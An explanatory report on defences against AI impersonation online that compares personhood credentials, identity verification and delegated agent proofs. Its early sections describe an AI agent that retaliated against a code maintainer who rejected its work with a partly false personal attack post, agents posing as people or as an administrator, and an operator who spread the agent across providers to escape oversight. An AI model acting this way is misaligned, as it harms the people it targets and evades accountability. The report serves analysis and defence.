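# Verifying identity versus verifying humanity as defenses against AI impersonation online

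## AI impersonation and what a check can establish

AI impersonation online is the use of AI software to pass as a human, either a particular person or an unspecified one. It has become a practical concern because AI agents, which post, message or buy things with little step-by-step human direction, now use the same sites as people, often through the same kinds of account. Some proposed responses would require account holders to prove that a person is behind the account. Others would establish who is responsible for the account, examine devices and behavior, or legally require bots to identify themselves. A case from February 2026 shows why these proposals address separate questions.

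### The MJ Rathbun case

Volunteers maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that coding agents had sent the project a surge of poor contributions, and that it had begun to require a human to show that they understood any new code. On 10 February, Shambaugh applied that rule to an account called MJ Rathbun on GitHub, where the project keeps its code, and closed the account's request to add a small speed improvement.

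The account belonged to an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software released about two weeks earlier. OpenClaw lets people start an agent on their own computer, give it a personality in a text file and leave it to work across the internet. On 11 February the agent published a post of about 1,100 words on its own website, accusing Shambaugh by name of prejudice and insecurity. It had searched his record of contributions and his personal information for material, and some of the details in the post were false. The agent also linked to the post in the discussion of the rejected code, with the line "Judge the code, not the coder", which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the next day. It later posted an apology but kept submitting code to other projects.

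Shambaugh could not find out whose agent it was. No AI company ran it, so none could switch it off, and the software was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. In his second post, he reported that nobody had come forward. He also informally estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. For his third post, he plotted the agent's GitHub activity and found that it continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The agent published its attack eight hours into that period. No person keeps those hours, though a person could still have ordered the attack post.

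The operator wrote to Shambaugh anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh's fourth post carries the operator's account, and Schneier linked to it on 20 February in *Malicious AI* (2026). The operator described a social experiment in scientific coding. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual computer, and the operator switched among models from several providers so that no single company saw all of the agent's activity. The operator claimed to have sent only messages of five to ten words, and denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand.

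Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. Shambaugh was the target of the attack, but he sets out the evidence against his own view, including that nobody can verify the operator's statement. Willison raised the same doubt, noting that an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted but that it is also trivial to prompt one to do it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified.

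The case is an unusual example of impersonation because the agent did not hide what it was. In its post, it complained that AI agents were unwelcome, and Shambaugh had recognised it as software before the attack appeared. A test for a human being would have confirmed what he already knew, but he still would have lacked the name of someone who could be held to account. Other agents have posed as people. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes later incidents in which agents edited a wiki under a name chosen to resemble its administrator's and, in a separate security test, invented human identities to deceive people.

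### Sybil collapse and attribution collapse

In *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online*, Georgetown University researcher Renée DiResta uses the Rathbun case to distinguish two kinds of breakdown. She calls one of them "Sybil collapse", in which systems that assume their participants are separate, countable people stop working because one human can run a thousand convincing agents. Such systems include consultations on government rules, product reviews and petitions. The name comes from the Sybil attack, the computer security term for one actor running many accounts that pose as independent participants.

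Such attacks are much older than AI agents. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that they used to depend on human labour, which limited their scale and quality. Without that limit, it becomes hard to tell what real people think, even when they are the majority. The restaurant chain Cracker Barrel dropped a new logo after an online backlash, and one analysis that DiResta cites attributed 44.5% of the posts in the first 24 hours to automation. Estimates varied. Real customers disliked the logo too, but the company had no reliable way to tell how many.

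DiResta uses "attribution collapse" to mean the point at which nobody can tell whether an agent is acting as a person, on a person's behalf or instead of them. An agent acting as a person impersonates them, one acting on their behalf carries out their wishes, and one acting instead of them substitutes its own judgement for theirs. DiResta saw this confusion in a WhatsApp group, where a member had given an OpenClaw agent access to his account and it answered a thread for him. The style was noticeably different from his. When asked directly, the agent acknowledged being a bot, and the moderator removed it and made the group humans-only. Until someone asked, the other members could not have known whether their friend had written what they were reading, told an agent what to write or done neither.

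Human activity can also be mistaken for AI. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that much of the striking behaviour on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, was plainly people posing as AI. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study that attributed 54% of Moltbook activity to humans, although he could not tell whether that meant people typing posts themselves or prompting their agents.

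Either failure can occur without the other. Rathbun was one agent with one account, so a limit of one account per person would not have affected it. A thousand agents that all truthfully named the same owner would still distort a petition unless someone counted owners instead of signatures.

### What the traffic figures measure

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, provides one measure of how much web traffic is automated. On 3 June 2026 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bot traffic had exceeded human traffic for the first time, which he had not expected until 2027. Tom's Hardware's *‘Bots have now passed human traffic online,’ Cloudflare boss laments* (2026) gave the split as 57.5% automated and 42.5% human. Prince called the data "a bit messy" and could not say exactly when bots had overtaken humans.

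Those percentages count HTTP requests, the messages that a browser or program sends to fetch all or part of a web page. An AI assistant comparing flights can send many requests in seconds, while a person watching films or scrolling through a feed loads far fewer pages for the time spent. People remain the main users of the web by time spent, as Tom's Hardware notes. Automated traffic also includes crawlers that collect text for AI models. These crawlers need no account and impersonate no one. Gibraltar has the highest automated share, 92.1%, and the article suggests that data centres inflate the numbers for some small places.

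The Cloudflare figure is good evidence that automated visitors are now normal, but it doesn't show what share of accounts, posts or reviews comes from agents passing as people. DiResta mentions reports that machines generate roughly half of new online content. That figure is more relevant, but it includes text that a person requested and then published under their own name.

### Five claims a check might support

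A service worried about either failure has to decide what it wants a check to establish. A check might support the claim that a human is present, that this human is unique within the service, that this is a particular person, that the person has some attribute such as being an adult, or that an agent acts for a named principal, meaning a person or organisation that can be held accountable for it. These claims are separate, although people often treat them as stronger and weaker versions of one thing. Each can hold while the others fail or stay unknown.

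Of the things a check can establish, human presence is the easiest to confuse with the others. Websites use CAPTCHAs, which are small puzzles, to keep software out. Communications of the ACM's *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis* describes CAPTCHA farms, where low-wage workers solve the puzzles by hand so that bots can get through. A human does solve each puzzle, but the same worker can answer for hundreds of accounts, and the site doesn't learn who the worker is, how old they are, or on whose behalf the account will act afterwards.

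A check can limit each person to one identity without showing that a person is using it. In 2020 Ari Juels, a computer scientist at Cornell University, and colleagues proposed CanDID, a system that would use existing documents such as a driving licence to assign each user a single private identity. This would make it harder for anyone to create several identities, but Juels concedes that it does not ensure that the user, rather than an AI, carries out the user's activities. The site also would not learn which person it was dealing with.

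Knowing exactly which person an account belongs to leaves a similar gap. In Juels's example, a server receives a fingerprint scan when a remote user logs in, with no guarantee that the scan is legitimate or that anyone oversaw it. The data may match a named customer even though the customer's finger was never on the sensor. A bank that knows every customer's name may also let one customer open four accounts, and a name alone does not show whether someone is a qualified doctor.

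An attribute check is designed to reveal less to the service. A credential can show whether its holder is over 18 without revealing a birth date, name or address. Hundreds of millions of people would get the same result. One adult could use the credential for any number of accounts, hand the phone to a child, or let an AI agent use the credential.

AI notetakers now join Zoom meetings as proxies for their owners. DiResta thinks a notetaker could in principle prove whom it represents, perhaps through a device that its owner controls and could use to withdraw its authority. Even with that proof, the owner would still be absent, could send other notetakers to five more meetings at the same hour, and might be a company rather than a person.

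Proving uniqueness helps against Sybil collapse because it restores the ability to count distinct people. Proving delegation helps against attribution collapse because it connects an agent's actions to somebody who authorised them. Proving only that a human is present helps less than it seems to, because an operator with a hundred agents can complete a hundred sign-ups in person or pay someone else to.

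### Why puzzle tests stopped working

For most of the web's history, sites tested whether a human was present. The search engine AltaVista introduced the first such test in 1997, asking visitors to read distorted letters. A laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University later named these tests CAPTCHAs, short for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart. The designer looks for a task that is easy for people and hard for machines, and treats success as a sign that the visitor is human.

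Machine vision and then generative AI enabled computers to match people at reading letters and recognising pictures. CAPTCHA designers had meanwhile turned to behaviour. The "I'm not a robot" box scores mouse movements and typing patterns in the background, and Google's reCAPTCHA v3 computes a risk score from what a visitor does on the site. Mauro Migliardi of Padua University told Communications of the ACM that AI can now imitate a person's keyboard and mouse input. Adler and colleagues had judged CAPTCHAs inadequate against sophisticated AI in August 2024, before agents such as Rathbun were in general use. DiResta adds that language models can also produce photorealistic identity documents, which undermines the fallback of asking for an uploaded passport.

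Harder puzzles would mostly hinder human users. People with sensory or cognitive impairments, or limited command of the language, already struggle with the existing ones. Anyone who clears their browsing data for privacy looks "like a machine", in Migliardi's words. Juels concludes that CAPTCHAs are no longer feasible, either technically or as a user experience. These are expert judgements, not measured pass rates, and sites still use CAPTCHAs widely. But none of these researchers proposes a better puzzle as the remedy.

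### Issuers, signatures and zero-knowledge proofs

Many of the proposed replacements do the difficult part of the test in advance. An issuer, which might be a government office or a company, checks a person carefully once and grants them a credential. The person, called the holder, keeps the credential, usually in a phone app. The verifier is the website or other service that asks for the credential and decides whether to accept it. A driving licence already works this way when a bar checks a customer's age, because the barman looks at the card without contacting the licensing authority.

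Online, a digital signature replaces the hologram and stiff plastic that the barman trusts. The issuer generates two mathematically linked numbers, called keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Its computer uses the private key and the text of the credential to calculate a third number, the signature. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the text, and changing a single character of the text makes the check fail. To forge a signature without the private key, an attacker would have to solve a problem such as factoring a very large number. Adler and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no efficient method was known for certain problems of this type. The protection lasts as long as that remains true of the problem and key length the issuer has chosen.

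Checking an ordinary digital signature reveals a lot about the signer. The verifier has to see the signed text, including any name and birth date in it, and two services that receive the same signature can tell that they have the same visitor. This is sometimes desirable. Estonia's national identity card, for example, lets citizens sign contracts online, and a contract is of little use if nobody can tell who signed it. A discussion forum needs much less information about its visitors.

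A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, a colour-blind man holds two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. A friend wants to convince him that the colours differ without telling him which is which. The man puts both balls behind his back, either swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A friend who can see the colours always answers correctly, while one who is bluffing has to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the man is convinced that the colours differ but still does not know which ball is red.

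The holder's phone uses algebra to compute a proof of a statement about a credential, such as "I hold a credential that this issuer signed, and the birth date in it is more than 18 years ago". The verifier checks the proof against the issuer's public key without seeing the holder's name or birth date. In DiResta's example, a student could prove that they are a student without naming their university. Adler and colleagues rely on such proofs for personhood credentials, which show only that the holder is a person.

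The mathematics has limits. Migliardi warns that a person who uses one credential across many sites may gradually build up a behavioural fingerprint that identifies them, regardless of what the proof conceals. If the issuer accepted a forged document, the credential still has a valid signature. The verifier can confirm that a genuine credential produced the proof, but not whether the holder was using the phone or had left it unlocked for an agent.

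## The case for proving that a person is behind the account

The most detailed case for asking account holders to prove that they are human comes from Adler and colleagues, 32 authors at companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft and universities such as Oxford and MIT. With personhood credentials, they would have people pass a check before opening an account, rather than try to judge from the account's behaviour whether a human is typing. They look for a check that software cannot pass.

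### From two weaknesses of AI to a credential

A website can observe a remote visitor only through text, images, sound and patterns of clicks, and AI systems can increasingly produce all of these convincingly and cheaply. *How Humans Take Back the Internet From AI Bots* (Bateman and Pickles, 2026) discusses the link-sharing site Digg, whose managers announced they were closing it because bots had overwhelmed defences they considered state of the art. Pickles once fought bots at Twitter and now works for Tools for Humanity, which sells a proof-of-humanity system, so he has a commercial interest in calling the threat existential.

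The usual substitutes for puzzle tests also have weaknesses. Adler and colleagues point out that a subscription fee deters poor users more than it deters profitable fraudsters, and that anyone can collect phone numbers and email addresses in bulk. Software that detects AI-written text would miss a large group of fake accounts that only repost what real people wrote.

According to the paper, AI systems still cannot convincingly pass as people offline, where someone has to appear in person, or break the best cryptography. If an issuer grants credentials only after an offline step, and holders later use cryptography to prove they have one, an AI system cannot obtain a credential in its own right because it cannot appear in person. It also cannot fabricate one because it cannot forge the proof. Every valid proof must therefore trace back to a human being who appeared in person.

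This conclusion covers where a credential came from but not who is using it now. It also does little against an operator with a thousand accounts unless something stops the operator from getting a credential for each one.

### One credential per issuer, and no trail between services

Adler and colleagues therefore require a credential limit, under which each issuer gives a person at most one credential. The issuer has to check at enrolment whether the applicant already has one. It also has to make credentials expire, or ask holders to authenticate again periodically, because people can lose, sell or steal them.

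The credentials must also provide unlinkable pseudonymity. A person uses a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody can use the credential to connect those pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the services pool their records. A service learns that the visitor holds a valid credential and, if the visitor agrees, that they have not used it there before.

The limit applies per issuer because Adler and colleagues do not want one body to decide who counts as a person everywhere. Having several issuers would give people a choice but make the limit less precise. A forum that accepts credentials from three issuers may end up with three accounts from one determined user. Adler and colleagues accept this because three accounts do far less damage than a hundred. The forum could also choose issuers whose rules few people satisfy at once, such as two states that each require residence.

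### A forum login, step by step

Adler and colleagues sketch a protocol that would meet both requirements. Suppose that Dana wants to join a gardening forum, f₁.

1. **Enrolment.** Dana shows the issuer some evidence that she is a person, such as a passport.
2. **Duplicate check.** The issuer looks for her passport number among those it has already accepted. If the number is there, it refuses her. Otherwise it marks the number as used, without needing to record which credential she receives.
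3. **Issuance.** Dana's phone picks a long random number s, her secret, and computes a matching public key P. The issuer lets her add exactly one public key to its list of valid keys. The secret never leaves her phone, and nobody has a practical way to work back from P to s.
4. **Pseudonym.** The phone computes n₁ = H(s, f₁). H is a hash function, a public recipe that turns any input into a random-looking string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and the string does not reveal the input.
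5. **Proof.** The phone sends n₁ to the forum with a zero-knowledge proof of this statement: "I know a secret s whose public key is on the issuer's list, and n₁ = H(s, f₁)." The forum checks the proof and stores n₁ beside Dana's new account. It does not learn s or which key on the list is hers.

Dana has to prove both that her key is on the list and that she computed n₁ correctly. If she proved only the first, she could send a different random string each time and join as often as she liked. Anybody could join with an invented secret if the key didn't have to be on the list.

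When Dana tries to open a second account, her phone has to use the same s, because she could register only one key. The forum's name is also the same, so the result is again n₁, which the forum finds in its records. Cryptographers call such a string a nullifier and first used the idea in electronic cash to catch people spending the same coin twice. A forum that wanted to allow three accounts per person could add a counter i to the formula, making it H(s, f₁, i), and require proof that i is 1, 2 or 3.

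A ban works the same way. The forum marks n₁ as banned, and Dana cannot get around this by changing her email address, phone number or computer.

If she also joins a chess forum, f₂, that forum receives n₂ = H(s, f₂). If the two forums compare their databases, they have only two random-looking strings, and they can't test whether the same person produced both without s. Even if the issuer remembers that P belongs to Dana, it can't help them because it doesn't know s.

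This protection covers only the credential. Dana might use the same email address at both forums, or her browser settings might give her away. Adler and colleagues also warn that an issuer that recorded when it enrolled her could guess that an account opened a minute later was hers. The list of keys also needs to be long, since proving that she holds one of only ten keys gives her little anonymity.

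Replacing a lost credential is more awkward. If Dana loses her phone, an issuer that kept no link between her and P cannot tell which key to cancel. If it lets her register another, she has two. Her new secret also produces new pseudonyms, so bans on the old ones no longer affect her. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that easy replacement weakens the limit, and suggest backup codes, hardware tokens or short expiry dates. Short expiry dates would also let Dana escape bans, unless she keeps the same secret when she renews.

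### Government documents and iris scans

The protocol depends on the issuer recognising applicants it has already enrolled. Adler and colleagues call the evidence used for this the "root of trust", and disagree among themselves about which kind of evidence is best.

A government document shows that a state once recognised this person, and the duplicate check shows that nobody has used the same document with this issuer before. Modern passports contain a chip with data that the state has digitally signed, so an issuer can detect a forgery. Many American identity cards lack this chip, so a remote issuer has to rely on a photograph or video, which AI can fake. The state does not have to run the system itself. For example, *zk-creds*, a project in the dissertation *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation*, constructs anonymous credentials from documents that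 governments have already issued. The weakness is that documents do not correspond exactly to people. A citizen of two countries can hold two passports, and an issuer that accepts both needs some other way to detect that they belong to the same person.

Biometric systems measure the body. The best known is World ID, from World, a company that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded as Worldcoin. A person looks into a football-sized orb that photographs their irises. A biometric issuer then compares the measurement with those of earlier applicants and refuses anyone it has already enrolled. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the orb encrypts the record so that the company cannot read it, and that there is no central database of individuals. When a service later asks for proof, an app uses the phone's camera to check the user against the encrypted record.

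The scan provides evidence that a living person stood in front of the orb and that their irises were new to the system. The software compares each newcomer with every existing member, so a larger system needs a lower error rate to stay reliable. If the software mistook two strangers for the same person once in a million comparisons, each newcomer to a system with 6 million members would produce six false matches on average, and the issuer would turn almost everyone away. With one error in a trillion comparisons, it would wrongly refuse about six newcomers in a million. Requiring a closer match reduces these refusals but lets more people enrol twice.

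Users also have to trust the device. World's product chief, Tiago Sada, told Fortune that "everything is open source and auditable". Adler and colleagues write that publishing the orb's design helps but does not fully establish the integrity of the hardware. They thank an employee of Tools for Humanity, which led World ID's early development, and state that they endorse no particular system. Regulators in several countries have investigated World's handling of biometric data.

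By its own count, World had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, far more than the membership of similar projects. Proof of Humanity had about 17,000 members in 2022, and Idena had several thousand. App downloads would be a poor way to update World's figure because downloading the app is not enough to prove that someone is human. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reported in October 2026 that the app manages three types of proof, and that the one called Proof of Human still requires a visit to an orb.

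World has been looking for places where people can use its credential. In July 2026 its foundation raised about $52 million by selling its cryptocurrency. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) describes plans to expand World ID across the video service Zoom, the dating app Tinder and the document-signing service Docusign. In October, World announced that Zoom and financial firms including Bain Capital and VanEck were adopting its technology. The financial firms will keep orbs in their offices to enrol employees.

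On Zoom, a verified participant gets a small blue badge. Nusca reports that the badge signals both that the participant is human and that they are who they claim to be. A personhood credential provides only the first assurance, since by definition it does not reveal who its holder is. A bank worried about a fake video of its finance director also needs proof of identity, but an anonymous forum does not.

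World and its critics also disagree about who should provide the root of trust. Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents* describes a World white paper arguing that neither government digital identity nor Apple's Face ID can provide proper proof of humanity. The white paper also argues that a private proof reduces surveillance, because services that have it do not need to monitor users so closely. The article also reports the view of Phil Windley, who writes about digital identity, that private companies cannot supply the public foundation such a system needs. He favours a digital identity that a state endorses and governs. Each root has a different advantage for counting people. Irises can reveal duplicates across borders, while a state already has a register of its residents and a legal process for correcting it.

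### Vouching and meeting in person

A vouching network, or web of trust, relies on other people's word instead of a document or scan. The operator starts with a few members checked by another method. Newcomers join when enough existing members vouch for them, and software checks the pattern of connections for signs of fraud. A voucher who knows someone well has good evidence that the person exists. It is harder to establish that each person has only one credential, as Adler and colleagues point out, because someone can get one through coworkers and another through a chess club without either group knowing about the other.

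Vouching is also weaker when people meet only on a screen. BrightID, a vouching network, offered newcomers a video call in which verifiers asked them to perform simple tasks. *We are thinking about Proof of Personhood wrong* (Malolan, 2025) argues that AI tools can now fake such a call convincingly. Malolan writes for Reclaim Protocol, which has a rival method, and reports no test of BrightID. Still, his objection follows from Adler and colleagues' assumption that AI will learn to imitate online signals, which include video calls.

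In-person events avoid that problem. At a "pseudonym party", people gather at a set time and each receives one token without having to give a name. The token shows that a person was physically present at that time. If all parties in the system take place at the same time, nobody can attend two, so the organisers don't need passport numbers or iris records to find duplicates. They do have to stop people from rejoining the queue, and dishonest organisers could issue tokens to people who do not exist. Anyone who cannot travel or is working that day cannot get a token. Adler and colleagues mention these parties mainly as a way to choose the first members of a vouching network.

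### A formal framework for personhood and relationships

Adler and colleagues sketch their protocol only briefly. In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) aim to give such systems a rigorous foundation. They combine personhood credentials with verifiable relationship credentials, which people issue directly to each other to record real-world interactions and reputation. Holders can then use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they are real, unique and reputable, and can also add attributes such as age or membership of an institution.

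The framework defines security through "ideal functionalities", each of which describes an imaginary intermediary that everyone can trust completely and that does exactly what the designers want. A real protocol counts as secure if an attacker can achieve no more against it than against this intermediary. Choudhuri and colleagues define ideal functionalities for resistance to Sybil attacks, authenticated personhood and unlinkability, then give efficient constructions that satisfy them. Designers can therefore check a system against a precise definition of what it should prevent.

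The relationship credentials add information that a single enrolment check cannot provide. A newly bought personhood credential might be valid, but its buyer would not automatically have a history of dealings with people the forum trusts. Fraudsters could vouch for each other, so such a history would help only if it included people outside their circle. The constructions also rely on trusted authorities to attest that each person is unique, so if an authority enrols somebody twice, both credentials will be cryptographically valid.

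Software based on the same two types of credential already exists. LF Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a demonstration on Hedera, a shared digital ledger, in which companies, universities or communities issue credentials. Each issuer confirms that a holder is unique within its own ecosystem. Someone who works for a company and studies at a university could therefore get two credentials, and a forum that accepts both would again have to decide how much duplication to tolerate.

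### Agents that hire people

An AI agent cannot enrol in person at an issuer's office, but an agent with money can pay somebody to do so. The hired person enrols honestly, passes every check and then gives the agent access to the credential. The issuer has made no mistake, and the forum receives a valid proof. Requiring enrolment in person therefore does not guarantee that an AI agent cannot use a credential.

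Adler and colleagues expect that limiting each person to one credential per issuer will reduce the supply of credentials for hire and raise their price. A worker in a CAPTCHA farm can solve puzzles all day for a fraction of a cent each, but can enrol with a given issuer only once and may later need that credential for their own accounts. Whether the limit has this effect in practice depends on the market for bought and rented credentials. Even if credentials are cheap, the operator of a thousand accounts needs the cooperation of a thousand people, or has to steal their credentials.

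An offline step that happened long ago is a greater danger to the premise. Tobin South, a co-author of the proposal, says in MIT's *3 Questions* that applicants will have to show up in person or have a relationship with the government, such as a tax number. A tax number shows that its owner dealt with the state at some point, but if the issuer accepts it through a web form, a thief who knows the number, or the thief's software, can apply from anywhere. The issuer needs evidence that the number belongs to the applicant, which a passport chip or a visit to an office can help provide.

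### What AI's attacks on cryptography mean for credentials

The argument for personhood credentials assumes that AI cannot forge digital signatures, and that assumption needs more qualification at the end of 2026 than it did in 2024. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview attacked HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the model worked from two public keys that researchers had set as challenges and recovered keys that would let it sign as their owners. This took a few hours on one server. No deployed system was affected.

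On 30 November, Anthropic published an AI-found method for attacking a type of lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and some problems about such grids appear to be hard even for quantum computers. Several new US standards rely on that difficulty, including ML-DSA for digital signatures and ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys. The attack requires a large quantum computer. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the attack has an advantage only on extremely large versions of the problem, while the standards use much smaller ones. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that, against the current standards, the attack takes vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. It also expects others to improve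 the attack soon.

The US standards agency, NIST (2026), responded on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It urged organisations to move to those standards faster. A designer starting work on a credential system today therefore still has signature standards that NIST considers secure.

The older cryptography that most systems still use is more in doubt. On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of it. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies believe these discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the government has not said which systems are affected.

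Outside experts have tried to work it out from the accompanying guidance. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda concluded that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, thought the same list of algorithms mostly repeated earlier advice, but conceded that the public wording does not settle the matter. Their disagreement matters for personhood credentials because many digital signatures and many of the most compact zero-knowledge proofs use elliptic curves. Some other proof systems rely on hash functions instead.

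An attacker who could forge the issuer's signature or the holder's proof in a credential system could invent as many people as they liked. The issuer could stop this by switching to a stronger algorithm and issuing new credentials, but it would have to enrol or contact everyone again.

The loss of privacy would be permanent. In Dana's case, an attacker who learned to compute secrets from public keys could take the issuer's list, recover every s and calculate H(s, f₁) and H(s, f₂). The attacker could then match the results against the forums' old records and connect her gardening account to her chess account, years after she opened them. If the issuer had kept a record of whose key was whose, the attacker could add her name. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping no such record and by choosing from the start algorithms that should resist quantum computers. CIRG also recommends combining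 schemes with different mathematical foundations and making each scheme quick to replace.

### When a verified person hands over the account

The largest gap in the case for personhood credentials is that a verified person can let an AI use her account, which takes no forgery or hired stranger. Dana can enrol in person, join the forum and give her password to an AI agent, which then writes posts under her verified account. Malolan considers it impossible for an app to verify that a human is performing each action, especially now that anyone can run a capable agent on their own computer. In World ID's partnerships with gaming companies, for example, the iris scan shows that a human registered for a competition, but not that a human is playing.

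Adler and colleagues concede the point with the example of someone who opens a verified account on a dating site and lets an agent use it to deceive people. They expect the site to struggle to notice, and suggest that it look for signs such as activity at all hours. That would bring back the kind of behavioural test the credential was meant to make less necessary.

They reply that the credential limits how many accounts a person can have, whoever writes the posts. The deceiver on the dating site has one profile instead of hundreds, and cannot simply open another after a ban. The same reasoning applies to public consultations. In 2017, bots submitted nearly 18 million comments to a US regulator that was considering whether to repeal its net neutrality rules. If the regulator had accepted only one comment per credential, people could still have used AI to write theirs, but the campaign would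 have needed nearly 18 million people's credentials.

Malolan reaches a similar conclusion, and calls proof of personhood an "anchor of scarcity". He would have services assume that an AI agent produces everything an account does. In his view, what matters is that the person behind the account has something to lose. He compares this to a passport, because a traveller barred from a country cannot easily get a new passport and try again under another identity.

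He also wants services to share their lists of banned users, which conflicts with the privacy that Adler and colleagues require. The chess forum cannot recognise n₁, because Dana appears there as n₂. The forums could agree to use the same name in the recipe, but then they would both see the same pseudonym and could connect all her posts. The dissertation *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity* also covers anonymous blocklisting, which may avoid this problem. In principle, Dana's phone could prove to the chess forum that none of the pseudonyms on the gardening forum's banned list came from her secret, without revealing which pseudonym she used there.

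The reply works well where the damage depends on the number of accounts, as with petitions, product reviews, free trials and ticket sales. It is much weaker where one account is enough, as when a fraudster spends weeks gaining one victim's trust. A limit on accounts would not have stopped MJ Rathbun either, although if GitHub had required a credential, it could have banned the operator permanently without knowing who it was. A community that promises its members conversation with other humans cannot keep that promise by checking credentials when people join.

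Repeated checks can narrow the gap at particular moments. When Zoom asks a participant to match the record from an orb, it gets evidence of who is in front of the camera at that point in the call. A forum could ask for a new check before a vote. Checking before every comment would be tiresome, and the person at the camera could still be approving text that an agent wrote.

### Lending a proof to an agent

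Some services may prefer to let people delegate openly to AI agents. Adler and colleagues suggest that an agent could carry proof that it acts for a credential holder. A marketplace could then accept agents that negotiate for real customers and reject those whose supposed owners do not exist. It could also recognise that five seemingly independent bidders belong to the same person, without learning that person's name. If an agent caused trouble and its owner did nothing, the marketplace could suspend the owner's ability to verify any agents.

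The paper draws on economics to predict that voluntary proof will become informative. People with trustworthy agents have an incentive to verify them, so others will begin to suspect the agents that remain unverified. This requires credentials to be common, because if most honest users have none, an agent without proof is probably working for one of them.

World's white paper promises agents that websites will recognise as acting for a human instead of blocking as bots. In October 2026, the company introduced a package for banks. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that the package combines cryptographic credentials with AI agent verification and liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera. Webrazzi's *Sam Altman'ın World'ünden bankalara özel kimlik doğrulama çözümü* (2026) calls the package "World ID for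 Agents". That same month, EconoTimes described World's checks for agents acting on a person's behalf as possibilities the company had outlined. These are the company's plans and product descriptions, and they do not measure how much fraud the tools prevent.

A delegated proof would show a bank that a unique human is behind an agent, but would not by itself show what that human had allowed the agent to do, such as whether it could spend $50 or empty the account. Nor would it show a customer cheated by the agent whom to sue. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that legal claims against an agent's owner depend on identifying that owner, which a personhood credential alone cannot do. They expect that some services will need to verify the specific person or organisation for whom an agent acts.

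## The case for verifying who answers for an account or agent

A customer cheated by an agent needs somebody to sue, and a personhood credential does not name anyone. Advocates of identity checks therefore argue that it matters little whether a person or a program typed a message, as long as someone identifiable answers for it. DiResta, who also supports personhood credentials, expects the spread of agents to force services to verify that somebody is morally and legally responsible for what happens online. Proof of Talk, a conference organiser that surveyed the field in September 2026, calls personhood a proxy for accountability and argues that software with a named principal can be more accountable than an anonymous human.

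Some of the costliest impersonations involve real people lying about who they are. DiResta recounts how an employee of the engineering company Arup wired about $25.5 million to criminals after a video conference with deepfakes of his finance chief and several colleagues. Humans were behind the call, so it might have passed a check for human involvement. The employee needed to know whether his finance chief was there. North Korean workers who use AI in interviews to get remote jobs at American companies are human too, and their employers need to know who they are.

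An openly automated agent can be easier to deal with when people know who is responsible for it. If an airline's booking agent charges a passenger twice, the passenger knows which company owes the refund. People also have a reason to be careful when they know they can be identified, because a forum can ban them and a court can make them pay damages. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun stayed anonymous and so faced neither risk.

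### Establishing a name online

The US standards agency, NIST, sets rules for federal agencies on checking identity online, which other organisations may also adopt. It finished revising them in July 2025 after almost four years and nearly 6,000 public comments. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) covers the enrolment stage, called identity proofing. This is for services that need to connect actions with one known individual, and the examples range from financial transactions to changing the rate at which a dam releases water.

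Suppose that Dana, the forum member from the earlier example, applies online for a government benefit. The process has three checks, followed by enrolment:

1. **Resolution.** The provider collects one or two pieces of evidence, such as a driving licence, and enough details to distinguish Dana from everyone else it serves.
2. **Validation.** It checks that the licence is genuine and compares the details with a reliable record.
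3. **Verification.** It checks that the applicant is the person to whom the state issued the licence, for instance by comparing her face with the portrait.
4. **Enrolment.** It opens an account, gives her a way to log in, and sends a notice to an address it has validated. If an impostor has applied in Dana's name, the notice may alert her.

There are three levels of assurance. Level 1 is designed to stop automated mass enrolment and invented identities. Level 2 requires more evidence and stricter checks to also resist targeted attacks and basic forgeries. The whole process at either level can take place remotely without staff. Level 3 requires a supervised on-site session in which a trained staff member deals directly with the applicant and the provider records at least one biometric.

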